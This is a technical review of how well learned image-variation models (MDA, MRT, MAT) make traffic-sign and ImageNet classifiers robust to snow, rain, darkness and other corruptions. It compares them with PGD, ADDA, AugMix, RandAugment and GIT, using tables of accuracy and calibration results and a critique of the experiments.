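The darkness in CURE-TSR's test signs also comes from software, although Robey describes them as signs "taken at night". Software effects are useful in an experiment because they can be added to existing footage. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) explains that the related detection dataset keeps the original video as a baseline, so the same sign is available with and without the effect. A fall in accuracy then comes from the effect and not from a different choice of signs.

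The result is still interesting because the variation model, learned from real differences in light, helped with software-generated darkness that was new to it, on a new set of signs. But the experiment doesn't test the engineer's actual problem, and *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that high benchmark accuracy doesn't necessarily carry over to real driving.

### How much of the snow gain survives reuse

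A gain of 10.2 points on snowy signs is hard to judge without knowing how much a variation model could achieve there at best. In a separate experiment, Robey and colleagues learned each variation model on the same dataset as the classifier, using unlabelled images with and without the change. They also included ADDA, a domain adaptation method that uses the same unlabelled images but has no variation model. These are the results, again in per cent:

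| Dataset | Change | ERM | PGD | ADDA | MRT | MDA | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Dark to bright | 30.5 | 36.2 | 60.1 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 52.2 |
| SVHN | Low to high contrast | 55.9 | 57.9 | 54.6 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 55.2 |
| GTSRB | Dark to bright | 40.3 | 34.7 | 27.6 | 50.4 | 48.3 | 64.8 |
| GTSRB | Low to high contrast | 44.5 | 41.9 | 14.7 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 55.1 |
| CURE-TSR | Clear to snowy | 52.0 | 53.0 | 16.1 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
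| CURE-TSR | Clear to hazy | 57.2 | 50.9 | 49.2 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 74.6 |
| CURE-TSR | Clear to rainy | 62.6 | 62.3 | 16.5 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 75.3 |

For snow on CURE-TSR, ERM and PGD have exactly the same scores here as in the reuse test, 52.0% and 53.0%. This strongly suggests that both experiments used the same test images, and even the same baseline classifiers. We can therefore calculate the recovered share, which is the gain from the reused model divided by the gain from the model learned on CURE-TSR. For MDA it is

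$$\frac{62.2-52.0}{74.5-52.0}=\frac{10.2}{22.5}\approx 45\%$$

MRT recovered 7.4 of 22.0 points (34%), and MAT recovered 7.4 of 20.3 (36%). Reusing the model kept between a third and a half of the benefit. The differences between the algorithms' shares mean little, because small errors in the scores can change the shares substantially. If MDA's true accuracy with the reused model were two points lower, its share would fall from 45% to 36%.

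Some of the missing 55% may come from a difference in the snow, rather than from the change from ImageNet objects to road signs. One program produced the snow in ImageNet-C, and different video-effects software produced the snow in CURE-TSR. The model learned on CURE-TSR was trained on the same kind of snow that appeared in the test, while the reused model had learned ImageNet-C's version.

Image size is another possible cause. Robey and colleagues used ImageNet photographs of 224×224 pixels but CURE-TSR signs of 32×32. If a model learned to draw snowflakes a few pixels wide on the photographs and then drew them at the same size on the signs, each flake would cover a much larger part of the image. Enlarging the signs first would avoid this but would blur them, making them unlike the photographs the model trained on. Temel and colleagues report that the original crops range from 3×7 to 206×277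 pixels. A uniform change in brightness doesn't have this size problem because it adds no flakes or streaks.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that a variation model learned from light snow in the target dataset works better than one learned from snow in ImageNet. Robey and colleagues learned a model from clear CURE-TSR signs and signs with level 2 snow, then trained a classifier with MRT, using labels only for the clear signs. The classifier scored 88.0% on level 3 snow, 77.8% on level 4 and 70.7% on level 5, the heaviest. With the reused ImageNet model, MRT scored 59.4% on snow of at most level 5. If the two experiments used comparable sets of signs, an engineer who has some unlabelled pictures of the new signs in light snow would do better to learn a new variation model than to reuse one.

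In the same experiment, a standard classifier that also trained on labelled signs with level 2 snow scored only 60.9% on level 5. The variation model therefore helped more with heavy snow than labelled examples of light snow did. One likely reason is that the model's random settings produce many different versions of each sign.

### Domain adaptation on the same signs

ADDA (Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation) first trains a classifier on labelled images without the change. It then trains a second encoder on the changed images until a discriminator can't distinguish their features from those of the unchanged images. In principle, the original classifier can then use these features to label the changed images.

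On snowy CURE-TSR signs, MDA with the reused ImageNet model scored 62.2% and ADDA scored 16.1%, even though ADDA had unlabelled snowy signs from the new dataset and the reused model had none. But the adaptation clearly failed. ADDA scored 35.9 points below standard training, which made no attempt to adapt, and random guessing among the 14 types of sign would score about 7%. We therefore can't infer much from this result about how well a working adaptation method would do with the same images.

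ADDA beat standard training in only one of the seven tests, on bright SVHN images, where it gained 29.6 points. It probably failed in the others, including on snow, because it matches only the overall distributions of features, so it can swap the features of stop signs and yield signs without penalty. MUNIT's reconstruction losses and spatial content code make such a swap less likely.

Robey and colleagues' claim that their algorithms significantly outperform the baselines in every scenario holds for the best of the three in each scenario, but not for MAT, which scored below ADDA on bright SVHN images and slightly below standard training on high-contrast ones. MAT was the best method by far on bright GTSRB signs, but in the dissertation's version of that test, Robey reports 74.8% for MAT and 82.0% for MDA, which reverses their order. The ranking of the three algorithms is therefore much less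 reliable than the finding that at least one of them helps.

### Adversarial training across all nine reuse tests

The complete reuse table in the 2020 paper has nine rows, which cover the three tests on CURE-TSR, five in which the background behind small images of digits, letters or clothing changes colour, and one in which the images lose their colour. PGD scored below standard training in eight of them.

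| Test | ERM | PGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, background colour | 69.3 | 67.7 | −1.6 |
| QMNIST, background colour | 87.0 | 79.9 | −7.1 |
| EMNIST, background colour | 63.5 | 49.3 | −14.2 |
| KMNIST, background colour | 47.9 | 47.7 | −0.2 |
| USPS, background colour | 89.9 | 87.4 | −2.5 |
| SVHN and MNIST-M, loss of colour | 76.1 | 75.3 | −0.8 |
| CURE-TSR, darkness | 47.6 | 43.6 | −4.0 |
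| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0 | 53.0 | +1.0 |
| CURE-TSR, brightness | 41.5 | 40.2 | −1.3 |

PGD lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on average. Several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the losses on QMNIST, EMNIST and dark signs are larger, and no gain exceeds one point.

PGD trains on small pixel changes, and darkness and new background colours go far beyond these, so it isn't surprising that it failed to help. That doesn't explain why it did worse than standard training, but part of the reason may be that adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

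*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offers a more specific explanation. An image can be described as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe slow changes, such as a gradual shadow, and high frequencies describe fine detail, such as grain. The paper finds that adversarial training makes classifiers much more robust to high-frequency disturbances but less robust to those at the lowest frequencies. Fog and contrast changes are mainly low-frequency. On the most severe contrast change, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

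This could happen because a classifier that learns to ignore fine noise has to rely more on broad areas of light and colour, which darkness and a new background colour alter. Snow consists partly of small flakes, which add fine detail, and it is the only change in the nine tests for which PGD had an advantage. That result fits the explanation, but a one-point lead is too small to confirm it.

Frequency explains the results less well in the tests with variation models learned on the same dataset. PGD beat standard training by 5.7 points on bright SVHN images and by 2.0 on high-contrast ones, although both changes should be mainly low-frequency. On GTSRB, it did worse than standard training on the same changes, by 5.6 and 2.6 points. Frequency may explain part of PGD's poor results, but the dataset clearly matters too.

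It is also unclear how the PGD classifiers were trained. Robey and colleagues give the limit on pixel changes as 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The dissertation gives it as 0.3, almost ten times as much, yet the PGD scores are identical for the reuse tests that appear in both. Both describe twenty steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by at most 0.2, or 51/255, when starting from the original image, so a limit of 0.3 would have no effect. If the runs used the larger limit, the classifiers trained on much noisier images than the paper reports, and a smaller limit might have produced better results.

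Robey himself cautions that PGD was designed for a different kind of robustness and that comparisons should account for this. Beating PGD is therefore only modest evidence for reusing the learned model, especially in tests where PGD does worse than standard training.

The reuse table does not compare the learned model with AugMix, an ordinary augmentation method that would have been a more demanding baseline. This omission matters most for the two brightness tests, because AugMix with a brightness operation beat the learned model in the later SVHN experiment by Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres. The 25.4-point gain on dark signs shows that reusing a model is much better than not preparing for darkness, but a simple brightness adjustment might have worked as well. Snow is harder to simulate with hand-written code, so a learned model has more to offer there. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues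 later included AugMix in their own tests on CURE-TSR.

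## Weather learned on some object classes and reused on others

The snow test on traffic signs changed the objects, the program that drew the snow and the image size at once. Robey and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed only the objects. They learned variation models on ten classes of ImageNet photographs and used them to train classifiers for fifty other classes. This experiment also includes AugMix.

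### From fish to lizards

The model dataset consisted of ImageNet's classes 0 to 9, as clear photographs and as corrupted copies from ImageNet-C. In the usual numbering, these are seven fish, such as the goldfish and the tiger shark, and three birds (the cock, hen and ostrich). The new dataset was classes 10 to 59, nearly all other birds, amphibians, turtles, lizards, crocodiles and snakes.

Robey and colleagues used MUNIT to learn a separate variation model for each of five corruptions. They then trained a ResNet-50 classifier on clear photographs of the fifty new classes, using MDA with three random versions of every image, and tested it on photographs of those classes with the matching corruption. The same software made the corruptions for both groups of classes, so the snow in the test, for example, was the kind that the variation model had learned.

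The table gives the percentage of test photographs that each classifier labelled correctly. The figure in brackets is the percentage whose correct label was among the classifier's five most probable labels.

| Corruption | ERM | AugMix | MDA | Gain of MDA over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9 (49.9) | 1.10 (8.3) | 31.1 (61.2) | +10.2 |
| Contrast | 41.1 (73.4) | 0.72 (6.76) | 50.0 (79.5) | +8.9 |
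| Brightness | 26.9 (59.2) | 0.56 (5.20) | 53.0 (81.7) | +26.1 |
| Fog | 8.7 (29.5) | 29.1 (57.8) | 24.6 (50.8) | +15.9 |
| Frost | 16.3 (39.0) | 29.5 (58.4) | 36.0 (67.2) | +19.7 |

MDA beat standard training on all five corruptions, by 16.2 points on average. A model of frost learned from images of sharks and hens was also useful for images of lizards and snakes. The model also needed few examples. ImageNet-C has corrupted copies of only 50 photographs per class, so the ten classes supplied at most 500 different scenes.

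This is still a fairly easy test of reuse, because nearly all sixty classes are animals, often photographed against grass, sand or water. A variation model learned on fish might do less well on kitchen equipment. We can't calculate a recovered share, because the paper has no variation model learned on the fifty classes themselves. It also doesn't give the classifiers' accuracy on clear photographs of these classes, so we can't tell how much of the standard classifier's poor performance came from the corruption.

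The large gain on brightness may be inflated. Standard training scored 26.9% on brightness and 41.1% on contrast, but other results suggest that a standard ResNet-50 performs better on brightness than on contrast. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, it made 65% as many errors as AlexNet, an early neural network, on brightness and 79% as many on contrast. Robey and colleagues don't state which of the five severities they tested, and a harsher level of brightness might explain the reversal. The standard classifier might also have done unusually badly in that test, which would inflate the gain.

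### AugMix below the level of guessing

On snow, contrast and brightness, AugMix's top-1 and top-5 accuracies were both below chance, which is 2% and 10% respectively with fifty classes. Robey and colleagues treat this as a failure of the method and write that its accuracies "plummet" on these corruptions. An error in how they trained or tested AugMix seems more likely, although this is an inference and the paper mentions no such error.

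AugMix does not use the test corruptions in training, so the same trained classifier can be used for all five tests. It would be strange if that classifier recognised 29.1% of the animals in fog but only 0.56% in brightened photographs.

Scores below 2% are also harder to explain than scores of 2%. A classifier that had learned nothing would get about 2% right. To do consistently worse, it would probably have to recognise many of the animals and have its answers marked wrong. This could happen if the training and test programs numbered the classes differently, so that a correctly recognised iguana counted as a gecko. A better classifier would then score lower. AugMix's three scores fit this pattern, since they fall from snow to contrast to brightness while MDA's rise in the same order, but three scores are too few to establish the cause.

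AugMix's published results on ImageNet-C are much better. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 classes and measured its corruption error, which is its total error over the five severities as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better. *PixMix* (2021), which proposes a competing augmentation method, includes the same comparison.

| Corruption | Standard (Hendrycks and colleagues) | AugMix (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Standard (*PixMix*) | AugMix (*PixMix*) |
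|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86 | 75 | 80 | 73 |
| Contrast | 79 | 58 | 75 | 59 |
| Brightness | 65 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
| Fog | 75 | 67 | 69 | 58 |
| Frost | 81 | 72 | 78 | 74 |

AugMix reduced the error on all five corruptions in both sets of results. *NoisyMix* (2022) reports an average accuracy over all fifteen corruptions of 39.2% for a standard ResNet-50, 48.3% for one trained with AugMix, and 32.1% for one trained adversarially. On clear photographs, the adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 63.9%, compared with 76.1% for the standard one. Robey and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained classifier in their ImageNet experiment, but these figures suggest that it would have performed poorly.

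We can roughly estimate how a working AugMix would have scored on the fifty classes. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, AugMix lowered the corruption error on contrast from 79 to 58, a 27% reduction. If it had removed the same proportion of the standard classifier's errors on the fifty classes, its accuracy on contrast would have been about 57%, higher than MDA's 50.0%. The same calculation gives 31% on snow, level with MDA, and 35% on brightness, far below MDA's 53.0%.

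This estimate assumes that an improvement on 1,000 classes carries over to fifty. For fog and frost, where AugMix's reported scores are believable, the estimates are 18% and 26%, but AugMix scored 29.1% and 29.5%. The estimates for the other corruptions may also be too low.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that reuse across classes is better than standard training, but little evidence that it is better than AugMix. Among the believable results, MDA was 6.5 points better on frost and AugMix was 4.5 points better on fog, even though MDA's variation model had learned from foggy photographs and AugMix had no examples of fog. AugMix may have done well on fog because it blends several altered copies of a picture, which can wash it out much as fog does. The later tests on traffic signs by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues are a better guide to how the two methods compare.

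### Invariance in large and small classes

A variation model would be less useful if classifiers could transfer what they learn about weather from one class to another on their own. For example, a classifier trained on hens in all weathers but lizards only in sunshine might learn to ignore snow on lizards too. Zhou, Tajwar, Robey, Pappas, Hassani and colleagues (2022) tested a similar kind of transfer in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*

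They studied long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes have most of the images and many classes have only a few each. They made three of these from Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They rotated each character by a random angle in the first dataset, replaced the black background with a random dark shade in the second, and thickened or thinned the strokes in the third. They then removed images until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had five. They repeated this with 30 random orderings of the classes so that the results wouldn't depend on which characters were rare.

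A classifier is invariant to a change if its label probabilities stay the same when the change is applied. Zhou and colleagues measured departures from this with the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence, or eKLD:

$$\text{eKLD}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,x'\sim T(\cdot|x)}\left[\sum_j \hat P_w(j|x)\,\log\frac{\hat P_w(j|x)}{\hat P_w(j|x')}\right]$$

Here x is an image, T is the distribution of changes, such as random rotations, and x′ is a changed version of x. The classifier with weights w gives class j the probability P̂_w(j|x). The eKLD is zero if the probabilities never change and grows as they change more.

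As an invented example, suppose a two-class classifier gives an upright character probabilities of 90% and 10%. If rotation changes these to 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.002. If it changes them to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23. eKLD measures consistency, not accuracy, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer at every angle also has an eKLD of zero.

On all three datasets, the eKLD was higher for smaller classes. The classifiers were trained on thousands of rotated characters, but they were still sensitive to rotation in characters with few examples. Resampling, which samples small classes as often as large ones late in training, reduced the problem but did not remove it. Resampling repeats the same few images without adding new angles.

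Small classes had both fewer original characters and fewer rotations, and either could have caused their higher eKLD. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues built datasets in which every class started from five original characters and larger classes only had more altered copies of them. The eKLD still rose as classes got smaller, which suggests that the number of different alterations was the main cause.

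Zhou and colleagues did not explain why classifiers transfer invariance so poorly. Perin and Deny (2024) offer an explanation for changes such as rotation in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*. They trained three kinds of network on MNIST digits at eight angles but left out the upright version of one digit. The networks recognised the missing version much less reliably than other new test images, even after more than 1,000 passes through the training data. Accuracy improved when the training set included more angles.

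Their theory treats a very wide network as a method that compares each new image with its training images. Such a network can recognise an upright 5 if the image is similar enough to slightly rotated 5s in the training set and different enough from other digits. Training on an upright 3 and an upright 7 doesn't help it infer what an upright 5 looks like. The theory covers only changes that form a mathematical group, in which every change can be undone. Snow that hides part of an object can't be undone, so the theory supports the general point about classifiers but doesn't prove it for weather.

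### A generator without class labels

Zhou and colleagues address this with Generative Invariance Transfer (GIT), which trains a generator to learn the changes and then uses it to apply them to classes with few images. The generator receives an image but not its label. The image already contains the features of its class, so the generator only has to learn what else can vary. If lighting affects all traffic signs in a similar way, the generator can learn the effect mostly from common signs and apply it to rare ones.

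The generator is again MUNIT, but it learns from different data. Robey and colleagues used clear images as domain A and changed images as domain B. Zhou and colleagues used the whole long-tailed dataset for both domains, so the style code had to capture whatever varies between images but isn't part of the content. This removes the need to sort images by condition, but also means nobody chooses which change the generator learns.

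Zhou and colleagues trained GIT's generator on data that included the few images from the small classes, and they sampled all classes equally often. GIT is therefore weaker evidence for reuse on unseen objects than the ImageNet experiment, where the two groups of classes didn't overlap.

During classifier training, GIT replaces up to half of the images in each batch with random variations that keep the original labels. It normally changes only images from classes with at most K examples, where K ranges from 20 to 500 depending on the dataset. MDA always keeps the original image and adds the changed versions alongside it.

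On the Japanese characters, GIT made invariance much more even across classes. With resampling, it raised accuracy from 42.2% to 50.0% on the dataset with changed backgrounds and from 39.5% to 49.2% on the one with changed strokes. These figures give every class equal weight, as do those for the other datasets below. Zhou and colleagues also trained classifiers with the exact function that had produced the changes. These classifiers reached 44.2% on backgrounds and 53.6% on strokes, so the learned generator gave better results than the true function on backgrounds. The researchers suggest that the generator had also learned natural differences in handwriting, which the function left out.

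They did not use GIT for rotation because they knew of no successful attempt to teach rotation to a model like MUNIT. This is unsurprising, because MUNIT's style code acts uniformly over the whole image and has no direct way to rotate a character.

### Results on photographs

Zhou and colleagues then tested GIT on five long-tailed photograph datasets. GTSRB-LT is a version of the German traffic sign benchmark with 1,907 training images in its largest class and five in its smallest. CIFAR-10-LT, CIFAR-100-LT and TinyImageNet-LT contain small photographs of everyday objects and animals in 10, 100 and 200 classes, respectively. iNaturalist is naturally long-tailed and has 437,513 training photographs of 8,142 species.

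The table compares GIT with resampling alone, using two losses. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers, and LDAM makes the classifier separate rare classes from the others by a wider margin. All figures are percentages, and those for iNaturalist come from a single run.

| Dataset | ERM | Resampling, cross-entropy | The same with GIT | Resampling, LDAM | The same with GIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
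| GTSRB-LT | 68.88 | 64.45 | 75.19 | 77.25 | 81.39 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 70.74 | 74.28 | 77.25 | 76.73 | 78.76 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 38.69 | 40.97 | 42.73 | 43.21 | 44.35 |
| TinyImageNet-LT | 16.33 | 16.98 | 17.43 | 20.54 | 21.99 |
| iNaturalist | 47.27 | 57.57 | 54.99 | 57.55 | 53.05 |

GIT's biggest gain was on traffic signs, from 64.45% to 75.19% when added to resampling with cross-entropy. But standard training without resampling already reached 68.88%, which reduces the gain from 10.7 points to 6.3. Added to LDAM, the strongest method without GIT, it gained 4.1 points, from 77.25% to 81.39%. This last figure is a better guide to what GIT adds for an engineer who already uses a good method for rare classes.

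Traffic signs suit the method well because the photographs vary widely in light and background, and these changes affect different signs in similar ways. In Zhou and colleagues' sample images, the generator changes both light and background, even for signs from the smallest classes. The gains on CIFAR-100-LT and TinyImageNet-LT were less than two points.

### Harm to the large classes

GIT can also make a classifier worse on classes that already have many examples. On the Japanese characters, Zhou and colleagues applied it to every class and found that it could reduce invariance in the largest ones. On CIFAR-10-LT, using it on every class raised accuracy for small classes but lowered it for some large ones. The generated images are lower in quality than real photographs. A small class gains enough variety to make up for this, but a large class already has plenty of variety in its real photographs.

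The cutoff K limits the damage, and most of the benefit on traffic signs depended on it. There, GIT with cross-entropy scored 75.2% with a cutoff of 25 images but 66.2% without one, only 1.8 points above resampling alone. On CIFAR-100-LT, removing the cutoff turned a gain of 1.8 points into a loss of 1.2.

Resampling matters for the same reason. When Zhou and colleagues added GIT to standard training, without resampling or a cutoff, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 65.9% on GTSRB-LT and from 70.7% to 67.1% on CIFAR-10-LT. Most images in an ordinary batch come from large classes, so GIT mostly altered images that didn't need it.

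The engineer with American street signs, by contrast, has no night photographs of any sign, even the most common. A variation model may therefore help large classes too, as long as its images are good enough. But if the engineer later collects night photographs of the common signs, these results suggest using the variation model only for the rare ones.

### Comparison with RandAugment

RandAugment is a simpler alternative to GIT. It applies random operations from a fixed list, such as rotations and changes in contrast, and has only a few settings to tune. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on both CIFAR datasets, using resampling throughout. They also included focal loss, which puts more weight on images that the classifier labels with low confidence.

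| Dataset | Loss | RandAugment | GIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | Cross-entropy | 78.78 | 77.25 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | Focal | 78.02 | 76.87 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | LDAM | 77.67 | 78.76 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Cross-entropy | 45.53 | 42.73 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Focal | 45.15 | 41.25 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | LDAM | 43.36 | 44.35 |

RandAugment scored higher than GIT in four of the six comparisons. GIT scored higher in the two that used LDAM, but RandAugment had the best result on CIFAR-100-LT, and the two methods' best results on CIFAR-10-LT were practically equal. For these datasets, an engineer would have little reason to train a generator for 140,000 steps, as Zhou and colleagues did.

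RandAugment had the advantage of published settings its designers had already tuned for CIFAR. Zhou and colleagues did not test it on GTSRB-LT, where GIT had its largest gains. A test there would have been more informative, because a fixed list of operations can change a sign's brightness but can't replace its background.

### The loss on iNaturalist

Accuracy on iNaturalist fell by 2.6 points with cross-entropy, 3.2 with focal loss and 4.5 with LDAM, though Zhou and colleagues describe the result as no improvement. These drops occurred even though a cutoff of 20 images limited GIT to the small classes. With a single run, we can't tell how much of each drop was due to chance, but accuracy fell in all three comparisons.

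They suggest that the generator was not powerful enough to preserve the features of so many classes. Two species of bird may differ only in the colour of a wing bar. If the generator treats that colour as style, it can turn one species into the other without changing the label. Traffic signs are less prone to this problem because their designers made them easy to tell apart.

Short training may have contributed too. The generator trained for 100,000 steps with a batch size of one, so it trained on fewer than half of the 437,513 photographs even if each step used two new ones. On GTSRB-LT, it trained for 140,000 steps on a dataset of roughly 3,500 images. Robey and colleagues found that partly trained variation models gave less robust classifiers, so longer training might have reduced the loss on iNaturalist.

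Later work found a related problem in diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise. According to *CORAL* (2025), these models' internal representations of small classes overlap with those of large ones, which makes the generated images of small classes worse. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) reports better images of small classes when the early steps of generation depend less on the class. These results suggest that a generator should share general variation between classes but keep each class's distinguishing details separate. GIT starts from a real image of the right class, which should help preserve those details, but on iNaturalist this was apparently not enough.

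Other methods avoid generating images. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes a method that learns how features vary within large classes and adds this variation to the typical features of small ones. The method assumes that related classes vary in similar ways, a more cautious assumption than GIT's. For instance, the way photographs of one kind of finch vary may be a good guide to how photographs of another kind vary, but a poor guide for photographs of a mushroom.

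Newer generators have had more success with large collections of species. *Salient Concept-Aware Generative Data Augmentation* (2025) reports a 6.5% improvement over existing augmentation methods on long-tailed data, including iNaturalist, and the benefit is especially clear for small classes. However, its method trains a separate generator for each dataset, so this result doesn't show that a generator can be reused unchanged.

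## Repeat tests on traffic signs against adversarial training and AugMix

The 2020 tests on traffic signs left out AugMix, and AugMix's scores in the ImageNet experiment seemed to result from an error. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory included it in new tests on CURE-TSR, published in January 2026. Their variation model learned snow and rain from the same dataset they used for the classifiers, so the tests do not measure reuse. Instead, the tests compare the training methods and baselines under more favourable conditions than reuse, because the variation model already suits the signs.

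The classifier was the small network that Robey and colleagues had used. It was trained on 19,610 clear signs and tested on 3,334 signs at each of the five levels of snow and rain. Every method except standard training added one altered copy of each clear image, made by the variation model, by ten steps of PGD or by AugMix. This comparison is more even than the one in 2020, when MDA usually trained on three altered copies. The group trained each classifier five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

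They also trained the variation-model methods at two severities, 2 and 5. They define severity as the size of the nuisance space Δ but number it like the levels of CURE-TSR, so it is unclear whether the two variation models also learned from different images. Either way, the classifiers at severity 2 were trained on images with milder artificial weather.

### Calibration error

Besides accuracy, the group measured calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 70% probability to its chosen label on each of 100 signs, about 70 of those labels are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) computes by sorting the N test images into M bins by confidence:

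$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here acc(B_m) is the share of predictions in bin m that are correct, and conf(B_m) is the average confidence in that bin. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident on half the images and gets 70% of them right, and is 60% confident on the other half and gets 60% right. The first half contributes 0.5 × 20 = 10 points and the second contributes 0, so the ECE is 10%. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), binned estimates like this one are biased and depend heavily on the number of bins, so small differences in ECE should be given little weight.

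### Results in the heaviest snow and rain

The table gives the results at level 5, in per cent, with MDA, MRT and MAT trained at severity 5.

| Method | Accuracy, snow | ECE, snow | Accuracy, rain | ECE, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | below 70 | above 30 | 57.9 | above 30 |
| PGD | below 70 | above 30 | 54.0 | above 30 |
| AugMix | about 55 | 32 | 29.7 | 54.6 |
| MDA | 76.1 | about 20 | 59.2 | 20–22 |
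| MRT | 76.2 | about 20 | 59.5 | 20–22 |
| MAT | 75.8 | about 20 | 62.8 | 20.6 |

In snow, the three methods with a variation model perform about equally well and clearly beat the baselines. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues put the baselines at roughly 55 to 65%, so the lead over the best of them is about ten points. In 2020, Robey and colleagues reported a lead of 22.5 points for MDA with a snow model learned on CURE-TSR. MDA's accuracy was similar in both studies (74.5% in 2020 and 76.1% in the newer one), but standard training scored only 52.0% in 2020, so part of the older gain may come from a weak baseline. One possible reason for the weak baseline is the amount of training data. Temel and colleagues list only 7,292 clear real photographs for training, so the 19,610 images presumably include many from the game engine, which can make even a standard classifier more robust.

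The advantage in the snow test also depended on severity. At level 2, PGD still reached 96.6% and the best hybrid of random and gradient search reached 97.2%, so an engineer who expects only light snow would gain almost nothing from a variation model.

In rain, the accuracy gains over standard training are much smaller, at 1.3 points for MDA, 1.6 for MRT and 4.9 for MAT. Expected calibration error (ECE) improved much more, from above 30% with standard training to around 20 to 22% with MDA. If a classifier is overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, MDA was about 80% confident in the heaviest rain and standard training more than 88%, so the variation model mainly made the classifier less confident.

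The same calculation gives a less reassuring result for snow, where MDA's average confidence was about 96% although it mislabelled almost a quarter of the signs. Training with the variation model had made the classifier more accurate, but it was still overconfident. A car that asked the driver for help whenever its classifier's confidence was low would seldom ask in heavy snow.

### Why AugMix did so badly

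AugMix scored 28.2 points below standard training in the heaviest rain. Its average confidence was about 84%, again assuming overconfidence in every bin, but it classified fewer than a third of the signs correctly. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that hand-written operations are insufficient for this kind of weather, which may be true but doesn't explain why AugMix did worse than no augmentation.

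They ran AugMix without its Jensen-Shannon term, which rewards consistent predictions. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested this omission on CIFAR-10-C, the error was 26.9% with standard training, 13.1% with AugMix without the term, and 11.2% with the full method. Mixing alone gave 13.8 of the 15.7 points of improvement, so the missing term is unlikely to explain the collapse on its own.

A poor match between AugMix's operations and rain isn't enough to explain a loss of 28 points either. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested AugMix on ten new corruptions of ImageNet photographs, chosen to be unlike the established ones. On bright sparkles, AugMix lowered the error only from 32.4% to 32.3%, and in the worst of the ten cases it raised the error by just 1.3 points. An unsuitable augmentation usually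 gives no benefit, rather than a large loss.

The way AugMix alters signs may explain the result. The original recipe for CIFAR randomly flips images left to right before mixing them. If the Lincoln group kept this step, it would have turned "no left turn" signs into "no right turn" signs with the old label. Temel and colleagues found that training on signs flipped in both directions lowered accuracy on CURE-TSR by 6.78%. That is still far less than 28 points, and the same mistake should also hurt accuracy in clear weather. Until someone repeats the test with the full method, standard training is the safer baseline for judging the variation model.

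### Training on milder weather than the test

Training on milder artificial rain improved the classifiers' low scores in rain. When Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained them at severity 2, MAT's score at level 5 rose from 62.8% to 70.2% and MDA's from 59.2% to 66.1%. MAT then led standard training by 12.3 points. In snow, the heavier setting was better, though only by 2 to 3 points for MRT and one of the hybrids.

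The appearance of rain in CURE-TSR may explain the difference. Temel and colleagues report that the drops hide much of a sign even at level 1, and that most classifiers lose more accuracy between clear weather and level 1 than between any later levels. A variation model that generates mild rain therefore already exposes the classifier to most of the difficulty. One that generates the heaviest rain may cover the symbol completely, so the classifier trains on images that lack the information needed for the label.

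Robey and colleagues tested training on milder weather more directly in 2020. Their experiment with light snow, used earlier as a comparison for the reused snow model, also covered three other conditions. The variation models for MRT again learned from unlabelled level 2 images, while standard training and PGD could also use those images' labels. The table gives the percentage accuracy at each harder level.

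| Condition | Level | Standard training | PGD | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 3 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 88.0 |
| Snow | 4 | 74.8 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Snow | 5 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 3 | 55.2 | 83.8 | 83.9 |
| Haze | 4 | 54.0 | 63.1 | 79.1 |
| Haze | 5 | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Loss of colour | 3 | 87.9 | 84.7 | 90.5 |
| Loss of colour | 4 | 85.1 | 75.2 | 89.6 |
| Loss of colour | 5 | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 |
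| Rain | 3 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 |
| Rain | 4 | 71.7 | 66.4 | 78.7 |
| Rain | 5 | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |

MRT had the highest accuracy in all twelve cases. Its lead over the better baseline grew from level 3 to level 5 in snow (1.5 to 8.9 points), haze (0.1 to 16.7) and loss of colour (2.6 to 10.6). In rain the lead stayed close to eight points, as one would expect if most of the drop in accuracy occurs at the first level.

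In the haze row, standard training scored below 57.2% at every level, even though it had labelled hazy images. It scored 57.2% in the paper's separate test on hazy signs, where it had no hazy images to learn from, which suggests that something went wrong in the haze-row runs. PGD is the more believable baseline for haze, and MRT beats it only from level 4.

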